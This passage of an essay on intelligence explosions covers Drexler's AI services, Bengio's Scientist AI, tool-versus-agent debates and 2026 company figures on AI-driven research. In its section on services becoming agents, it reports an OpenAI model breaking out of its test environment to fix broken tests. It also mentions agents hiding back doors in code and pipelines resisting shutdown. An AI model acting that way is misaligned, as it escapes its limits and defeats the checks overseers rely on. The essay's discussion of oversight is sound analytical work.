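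Both accounts describe intelligence as spread across a network, but Heylighen expects its parts to become increasingly like a single brain, whereas the essay argues that they should stay separate enough to disagree and check one another. Heylighen's argument is also easier to test because it gives people a specific role. People would become less necessary as AI systems gained cameras, robot bodies and laboratories. Chalmers's point that engineers could give an AI a body applies here too.

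Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, gives AI a more central place. She expects one or more very capable AI systems to spread across the internet and connect search engines, apps and devices. People become part of such a system when they send it information and receive information back, which they can do with a phone. She thinks a global brain like this may already exist and, if not, will probably appear within five to ten years. It need not match people at everything, since today's chatbots are far better than people at some tasks and much worse at others.

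By this standard, someone who scrolls through recommended videos belongs to a global brain, because the system learns from what they watch and then chooses the next video. But that person is not helping to design better AI. Prescott's measure has the same problem, since it counts AI's achievements as humanity's whether or not people contribute to them. Whether people are part of the driver depends on how much more slowly the system would improve without them. Losing the viewer would hardly slow it, but losing a researcher whose judgement the machines cannot yet replace could slow it a great deal.

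## AI systems that improve AI without being agents

Organisations, enhanced people and brain emulations all have goals because people do, so we can't learn from them whether improving AI requires goals. Software is a better test, since developers can decide how much freedom to give it. Many writers assume that the software will be an agent. Hutter, for example, imagines a society of rational software agents that build their own successors, though he expects many of his points to hold whatever path the explosion takes. He finds Solomonoff's argument about computers that design faster computers the most compelling, and that argument requires only that AI systems do the research.

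### Degrees of agency

Agency comes in degrees. The LessWrong post *AGI isn't just a technology* places chess programs, which have limited agency, on the same spectrum as people, who make long-range plans with subgoals. The differences that matter most for AI research are how far ahead a system plans, whether it chooses its own subgoals, whether it retains anything from one task to the next, and whether it acts without approval.

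| System | Length of plan | Chooses its own subgoals? | Persists between tasks? | Acts without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | None | No | No | No |
| Route planner | One journey | No | No | No, the driver decides |
| Chess program | One game | Only within chess | No | Yes, but it can only move pieces |
| AI coding agent | Hours of work | Yes | Sometimes | Often |
| Human researcher | Years | Yes | Yes | Often |

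Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who distinguished tools from agents by what they do after working out which action would best achieve some result. A tool shows its answer to a person, as Google Maps displays a route, while an agent carries out the action.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three parts: intelligence, goals, and "affordances" (the range of actions open to the system). A completely paralysed person could be brilliant and still have no affordances. They claim that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they fear, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control.

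None of this determines where a system's goals come from. A coding agent may work for hours and choose every step itself while pursuing a goal that its user typed in.

### Research as a set of services

The best-known case for an intelligence explosion without a self-improving agent is *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of slides, summarizes the argument that the research and development behind AI systems is "a bunch of tasks to automate", and that automating those tasks makes AI technology better at improving AI technology.

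Drexler calls a system that performs such a task a service. LessWrong defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. Sotala (2020) counts superintelligent translation as a service, even though it would require a detailed understanding of history, science and engineering. Drexler uses the term "Comprehensive AI Services" for a situation in which services can do nearly every task, including developing new services.

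AI research already consists of fairly separate jobs, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. Drexler points out that none of them requires a system that is good at everything. For example, a company that wanted its language model to use less computing power might go through the cycle below. The steps roughly follow Drexler's description of how developers build a service, with invented numbers.

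1. A person sets the target and the budget: the model must keep its current test scores while using less computing power to run.
2. A proposal service reads the records of earlier experiments and suggests 1,000 changes to the model's design.
3. A forecasting service predicts how much each change would help and picks the best 50.
4. A programming service writes the code for those 50, and a separate service looks for bugs.
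5. An ordinary scheduling program trains 50 small models.
6. An analysis service compares the results and finds three changes that work well together.
7. A person approves a full-size training run. The new model needs 20% less computing power and replaces the old one in all the services above.

The same computers can now run 25% more copies of the model, so the proposal service can suggest 1,250 changes in the next cycle. If the target were higher test scores instead, the services would become more capable as well as more numerous. Either way, the improvement reaches the driver, which is the whole pipeline. No service redesigns itself, and none needs to retain information from the previous cycle, because the records store it.

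People find this arrangement unfamiliar because they learn by doing their own work, but software developers usually separate learning from doing the work. A self-driving car, for example, does not have to learn while it drives. Its maker can collect data from the whole fleet, which may cover millions of miles a day, use it to train a better driving program centrally, and send that program to every car.

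Drexler also argues that an agent would need great skill at developing AI to improve itself, and that its developers would have systems with that skill before they had a dangerous agent. They could use those systems in their research. Building the same skill into a single agent would be harder and gain them nothing.

Drexler's argument is persuasive about what an explosion requires, but less so when he infers that if AI can take over any given set of human tasks, it can take over all the tasks of AI research. The hardest part of research to turn into a bounded task is probably deciding which line of work to pursue for the next two years. A service could make that decision every month from the latest records, but it might abandon good ideas that take a long time to produce results. If so, the pipeline would need either a person or a system that can stick to a long plan.

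### A scientist that only answers questions

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose a different design, which they call Scientist AI. It combines a world model, which generates theories that might explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. A user supplies a question and a possible answer, and the machine returns the probability that the answer is right.

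That probability is an average over all the theories, weighted toward those that are simple and fit the data well. As in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, each extra bit of description halves a theory's weight. Bengio and colleagues hope this weighting will also keep hidden goals out of the system, since a theory with 10 extra bits of "agentic instructions" would start with about a thousandth of the weight it would have without them. They concede that the threat of hidden goals needs more research.

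The design also separates what people say from what is true. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that declares its product safe. The system records this as evidence that the company made the statement and leaves open whether the product is safe. A language model that only imitates human text lacks this safeguard against repeating the claim.

Scientist AI could still take part in research that involves experiments. Suppose two theories of why a training method works are equally likely. The system would look for experiments for which the theories predict opposite results, since these could show which is right. People would then run or simulate the experiments, add the results to the data, and ask the system again.

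Bengio and colleagues list AI research among the three main uses of Scientist AI. They want it to help human scientists find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent and, if so, how. An untrustworthy agent might do this research dishonestly, for example by proposing code with hidden back doors. Scientist AI is therefore meant to contribute to the step that Good assigned to his ultraintelligent machine, while having no preference about the outcome.

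Nobody has yet shown that the full design works. When Bengio and colleagues proposed it, researchers had tried the inference methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) has since given a formal argument that a predictor trained in this way can predict what agents will do without becoming one. It adds that people could still use the predictor as part of an agent.

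Turning a non-agentic system into an agent would be easy. As Bengio and colleagues explain, a user could repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, and include the results in the next question. Their own research cycle is similar, except that people ask the system only which experiment would be most informative, then run it themselves. But most experiments in AI research happen on computers, so a short program could replace those people. Together, the system and the program would then choose their own actions over many steps to reduce uncertainty, which is a kind of goal.

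### Whether agents make better researchers

Chalmers expected an explosion without goals to be "correspondingly limited" but did not explain why. Gwern gives two reasons. The economic one is that a person who has to approve every action becomes a bottleneck, just as people would if they still had to do the last 10% of AI research.

His other reason is that agents learn better, because they can pick the most useful data, run the most informative experiments, spend more computation on hard problems, and search for better designs for their own networks. A tool that learns only from a fixed set of data can't do any of these things.

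Choosing tests well can greatly reduce how many are needed. Suppose a program has to find a material's melting point to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing temperatures at random takes on the order of a thousand tests. If the program always tests the middle of the remaining range, it needs about ten.

That is a huge advantage, but a program that halves a range is a few lines of code, and nobody would call it an agent with goals of its own. Most of Gwern's examples are similar. A network that decides which part of an image to examine, or a search program that tries out network designs, makes choices within a narrow task. It doesn't need long-term plans or a desire to survive. Gwern shows that AI researchers should automate many choices, and Drexler's pipeline and Scientist AI both do this.

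Both sides use the Go program AlphaGo as evidence. Gwern notes that it first learned to predict human moves, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, which he takes to show the value of acting. Bengio and colleagues attribute its success to the rules of Go, which fit on one page and so let a computer generate endless practice games, a resource that a non-agent could also use. AlphaGo did prefer winning to losing, which makes it goal-directed by their definition, but its goals were limited to the game.

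Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose only to answer questions, which makes it as good as a tool, and sometimes it can do better by acting. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. It also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and gives little evidence about which one developers will build first or whether the difference is large enough to matter.

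Gwern's essay has held up better as a forecast than Drexler's claim that agents offer "no compelling value". Customers usually want a job done rather than advice on how to do it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense. But Drexler mainly objected to self-modifying agents with open-ended goals, and he expected people to want agents for particular tasks. A coding agent that works on one assignment for an afternoon and then stops could count as a service.

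### When services add up to an agent

A system given a bounded task may still act outside its bounds. Drexler argues that stronger optimisation makes a system concentrate on its task, so components of a research pipeline will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". But the supplement cites an OpenAI model, o1, that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Leaving the environment helped it finish the task, so a tighter focus on results might not have stopped it.

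A collection of services might also behave like an agent even if none of the individual services does. If the seven-step pipeline ran for a year with the instruction to keep raising test scores, and software replaced the two people, it would have a good deal of agency by the table's standards. It would pursue a goal over many steps, choose its own experiments, keep records from one cycle to the next, and act without approval.

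Drexler accepts that some combinations of components could behave in unexpected and harmful ways, and that radically unsafe agents might arise by accident when the components are tightly coupled. He has several answers:

- Many agents with separate tasks need not pursue a single goal, just as today's AI researchers advance the field without acting as one person.
- Developers can test stable components separately, and have independent services criticise one another's work.
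- Developers can notice which arrangements cause trouble and avoid them, which should be easier than controlling an agent that keeps rewriting itself.

These are reasons to think that a careful developer could keep the pipeline from becoming a dangerous agent, but they don't show that every developer will be careful. The danger depends on more than whether the pipeline meets a definition of an agent. A thermostat also works towards a target without approval, but it will not resist being switched off. A pipeline would resist only if some part of it could foresee the shutdown and plan around it, and developers can check for that more easily when the parts are separate.

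The forum post *Tools want to become agents* raises a different worry. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, the best plan may be to let the tool act as an agent, since it is one of the most capable resources its owner has. A person would still have to accept the plan. Drexler's safeguard is to have the tool rank plans by how well they would work if adopted, not by how likely people are to adopt them, so that being persuasive doesn't improve a plan's rank. That prevents manipulation, but the owner may still let the tool act as an agent, because the advice to do so may be sound.

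### Speed and control

How much keeping people in charge would slow an explosion depends on the cycle time. This table assumes that a person takes one day to approve each cycle.

| Automated part of the cycle | Cycles a year with approval | Cycles a year without approval |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 9 days | 36.5 | 40.6 |
| 1 day | 182.5 | 365 |
| 1 hour | 350 | 8,760 |

As long as a large training run takes about three months, approval adds almost no delay. If a cycle ever took an hour, a company that still asked for approval would take 25 times as long per cycle as a less cautious rival, and Gwern's economic argument would then become strong.

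Drexler answers that people need not approve every cycle. The products of basic research, such as a better training algorithm, don't affect the outside world until somebody applies them, so people could let the research loop run quickly and examine only the applications. This works as long as the experiments themselves are harmless, which is harder to guarantee when researchers are testing a system that can write and run its own code.

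Automatic checks could also replace some approvals. *AI and World Models* (2026) extends Bengio's idea to an "Engineer AI" that designs devices and has to prove that each is safe enough. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, so reliable software without AI could check these proofs in far less than a day. Each proof would be only as reliable as the model of the world it relied on. *AI Safety* describes another arrangement, in which an agent proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, and a predictor without goals estimates the consequences first.

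The feedback loop requires systems that improve AI and a way for the improvements to reach those systems. A series of bounded services could provide both without an agent, and none of the disputes above is about whether this is possible. More agentic systems might speed up the loop by removing delays and by handling research that can't be divided into short tasks. How much they would speed it up is an empirical question, and it could determine whether the result is an explosion or only rapid progress.

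Agency also affects who controls the result. If an agent drives the explosion, control depends partly on whether its goals match its owners', whereas with a set of services the goals come from whoever gives the instructions, which could be a small group with bad intentions. Drexler warns that comprehensive services would empower such people and would also make it easier for anyone to build a self-improving agent.

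## How much AI research is done by AI

AI systems already do part of the work of improving AI, and the companies that build them have begun to publish figures on how much. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both reported steep rises during 2026. But most of their figures measure how much work AI does, while an intelligence explosion depends on how much that work speeds up AI progress.

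### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025) distinguishes three ways AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms and training methods. In the chip-technology loop, they design better chips, and in the chip-production loop, they help make more of them. Forethought expects AI to take over the software work first and chip production last. The loops also get slower in that order, since developers can train a new model in months but need years to build a chip factory.

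Only the software loop could run almost entirely without people on today's machinery, because nearly all of its work happens on computers. AI could also do much of the design work for chips, but people would still have to make and test them. Producing chips without people would require robots that can build and equip factories. Forethought thinks that even if better software can't cause an intelligence explosion by itself, it might do so combined with better chips, or with better chips and more factories.

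Chip production can become part of the feedback loop long before robots do, because AI companies can pay people to build the factories. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of an office worker. It might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, which its owners could spend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that AI companies already benefit from such a loop, in which revenue from better models pays for computing power.

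Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its public share sale fits this description. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that the company's revenue was about $16.3 billion in the first half of the year. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives $4.6 billion for all of 2025, and adds that Anthropic spent more on computing power in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think investors, rather than customers, fund most of AI companies' spending. That seems less true of Anthropic so far, because at the end of June it still had about $132 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. But people do much of the work in this loop, from building the data centres to earning the money that customers pay.

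### What the companies measure

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role. If those ratings overstate it, 26% is too high, but the same bias would probably affect both months, so the increase is more reliable than either month's figure.

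Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. News headlines differ on how much of that code Claude writes. The Next Web published *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder published *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The amount of code is a poor guide to progress, because an engineer who used to write 100 careful lines might now accept 800 from Claude that do the same job.

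Anthropic has also compared Claude with its researchers at making research decisions, which is a more relevant measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude models released in 2025 beat the researchers half the time, and that a model called Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But making single decisions well is easier than running a project, where one bad decision can waste weeks.

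OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and announced that month that it had met the goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

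By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Before June, they ran for less total time than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI does not estimate what an agent's workday is worth. The agents would add 31% to the research workforce if their workday were worth a tenth of a person's, and would more than quadruple it if the two were worth the same.

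The median researcher at OpenAI uses more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's costs are presumably lower, but a company would be unlikely to devote that much computing power to agents it found useless.

The intern also needs a lot of help. Humans intervened at least once in over half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI does not distinguish between a one-line correction and an hour of a researcher's time, which would affect the speed of research very differently.

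OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Early in the year agents mostly wrote code, and by August they were doing much more technical support and monitoring of experiments. High-level planning still made up very little of the text they produced. This is weak evidence that people do the planning, because a decision that redirects a project may take only one sentence. But OpenAI separately says that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

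Anthropic's prospectus is more ambitious. On thezvi's reading, the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", so that AI improves AI, and the company warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. The Arabic-language outlet Elbadil reports in *أنثروبيك تقر في وثيقة الاكتتاب بقربها من الذكاء الاصطناعي المحسِّن لنفسه* that in a later version Anthropic added that it may soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The company has not classified any current model as having crossed that threshold. It also admits that it has recognised large accelerations in its development only after they happened, and promises to keep people in the research process for the foreseeable future.

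Sceptics cited by Elbadil suspect that some of this is marketing. A prospectus is meant to sell shares, and companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, so Anthropic had two reasons to mention an approaching explosion even if it was unlikely. Its admission that no model has crossed the threshold is easier to believe because it does less to attract investors.

### Research without researchers

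Outside researchers have tested whether agents can do a whole research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model is given data unlike its training data. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers.

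The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, internet access, and $3,000 to spend on AI models, plus computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for the conference. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

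The agents were much worse at deciding what to do. They began with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors', but abandoned them after small, unconvincing tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both ended with more than half of their AI budget unspent. The agents also asked AI reviewers to criticise their drafts, and the reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their results rather than designing better experiments.

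Two projects are too few to show how often agents fail. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had six days for work that took the original researchers months, though time was not the main problem if the agents left so much of their budget unused. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures. Both companies have since released stronger models.

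How much these failures matter for an intelligence explosion depends partly on how much progress at leading AI companies relies on open-ended research, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. Agents already beat human experts on some problems with a clear score, such as training a small language model more efficiently. If most progress consists of such improvements, agents could do a large part of it without writing a good conference paper. But if progress depends on occasional new ideas, people will remain essential until agents get better at finding them.

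### Why the pace need not double

Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. Faster coding saves only the time that people used to spend writing code, so overall progress can speed up by much less. According to The Next Web, Claude writes code so quickly that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic.

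The general rule is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times as fast, the work as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days: 15 to choose and design the experiments, 40 to write code, 25 to run the experiments, 10 to analyse the results, and 10 to review the code and decide what to keep. These numbers are invented. The table shows how long the project takes as AI speeds up different steps.

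| What changes | Length of project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Coding becomes 10 times as fast | 64 days | 1.6 times |
| Coding and analysis become 10 times as fast | 55 days | 1.8 times |
| The same, but there is twice as much code to review | 65 days | 1.5 times |
| Everything except running experiments becomes 10 times as fast | 32.5 days | 3.1 times |
| Everything except running experiments becomes instant | 25 days | 4 times |

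In the second row, AI has taken over two-thirds of the work that people did, but the overall speed-up is only 1.8 times. Speeding up the remaining 25 days of human work raises it to 3.1 times. The last tasks that AI takes over can therefore add more to the speed-up than the first, so a small speed-up today is poor evidence that later ones will be small.

The same rule gives a rough estimate of the speedup from Anthropic's 26%. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people have to supervise it.

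Computing power limits the gain further. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. A standard economic formula weights each input by its share of the cost. Under that formula, if researchers became four times as productive with no extra computing power, research output would be multiplied by the cube root of four, or about 1.6.

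OpenAI's data suggest that computing power is in short supply. In August, new security restrictions made it harder to work on OpenAI's Astra model, and in part of the company's research, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

Bottlenecks can also limit how much the software improves. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such cases to produce "growth spurts" that stall unless AI also improves the other process. Some programs have little room to improve. One that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most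 twice as fast.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI speeds up its own progress even if staff, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. They estimate that this requires a 15% gain in research productivity per point on Epoch AI's index, compared with a recent 9%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Studies at that time had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of about tenfold.

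Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% per point. But averaging over 16 points hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the recent rate would be 19% per point, well above the threshold. A twofold gain over those eight points would give 9%. The calculation therefore gives some reason to doubt that the loop already sustains itself, but doesn't rule it out.

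A self-sustaining loop might also improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think near-term acceleration is more likely on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. AI could then get rapidly better at optimising its own software, an explosion in what Chalmers calls G, while improving slowly at most other work, including many of the things people care about.

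### Claims that the singularity has begun

Some leaders of AI companies think the explosion is already under way. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk agrees. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, says humanity is in the "foothills of the singularity".

Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. This definition sets no minimum speed-up and doesn't require the process to continue. By that definition the singularity may well have begun, since OpenAI reports that many of its staff believe agents are meaningfully speeding up research. Axios adds that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

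Anthropic defines "recursive self-improvement" as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and writes, "We are not there yet". The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself on a path where AI makes research far more efficient but people still choose the direction, so that a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. Others accept that AI research is accelerating but object to letting the acceleration continue. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules mandatory.

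Much of the disagreement about whether the singularity has begun comes from different ideas of what is driving progress. If AI agents have to drive it alone, the two failed research projects and the interventions OpenAI's agents need are evidence that the singularity hasn't begun. If researchers who use agents also count, the feedback loop is clearly running, but it started when engineers first used computers to design better computers, though computers now do a larger share of the work.

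Growing computing power could also explain much of the progress without any help from AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms have made training about three times as efficient each year. If the two multiply, computing power accounts for a little under 60% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. A more recent estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year would reduce computing power's share to about 40%. Staff numbers at the leading companies also grew two- to threefold a year, which is another reason to expect rapid progress even if AI contributed little to research.

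The clearest test would be to keep staff and computing power constant for a year or two and see whether progress still sped up. A company with competitors is unlikely to try this. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask companies to publish how much of their research budget goes on people, on experiments and on running AI systems that do research. They found no public figures for spending on those AI systems, although OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.
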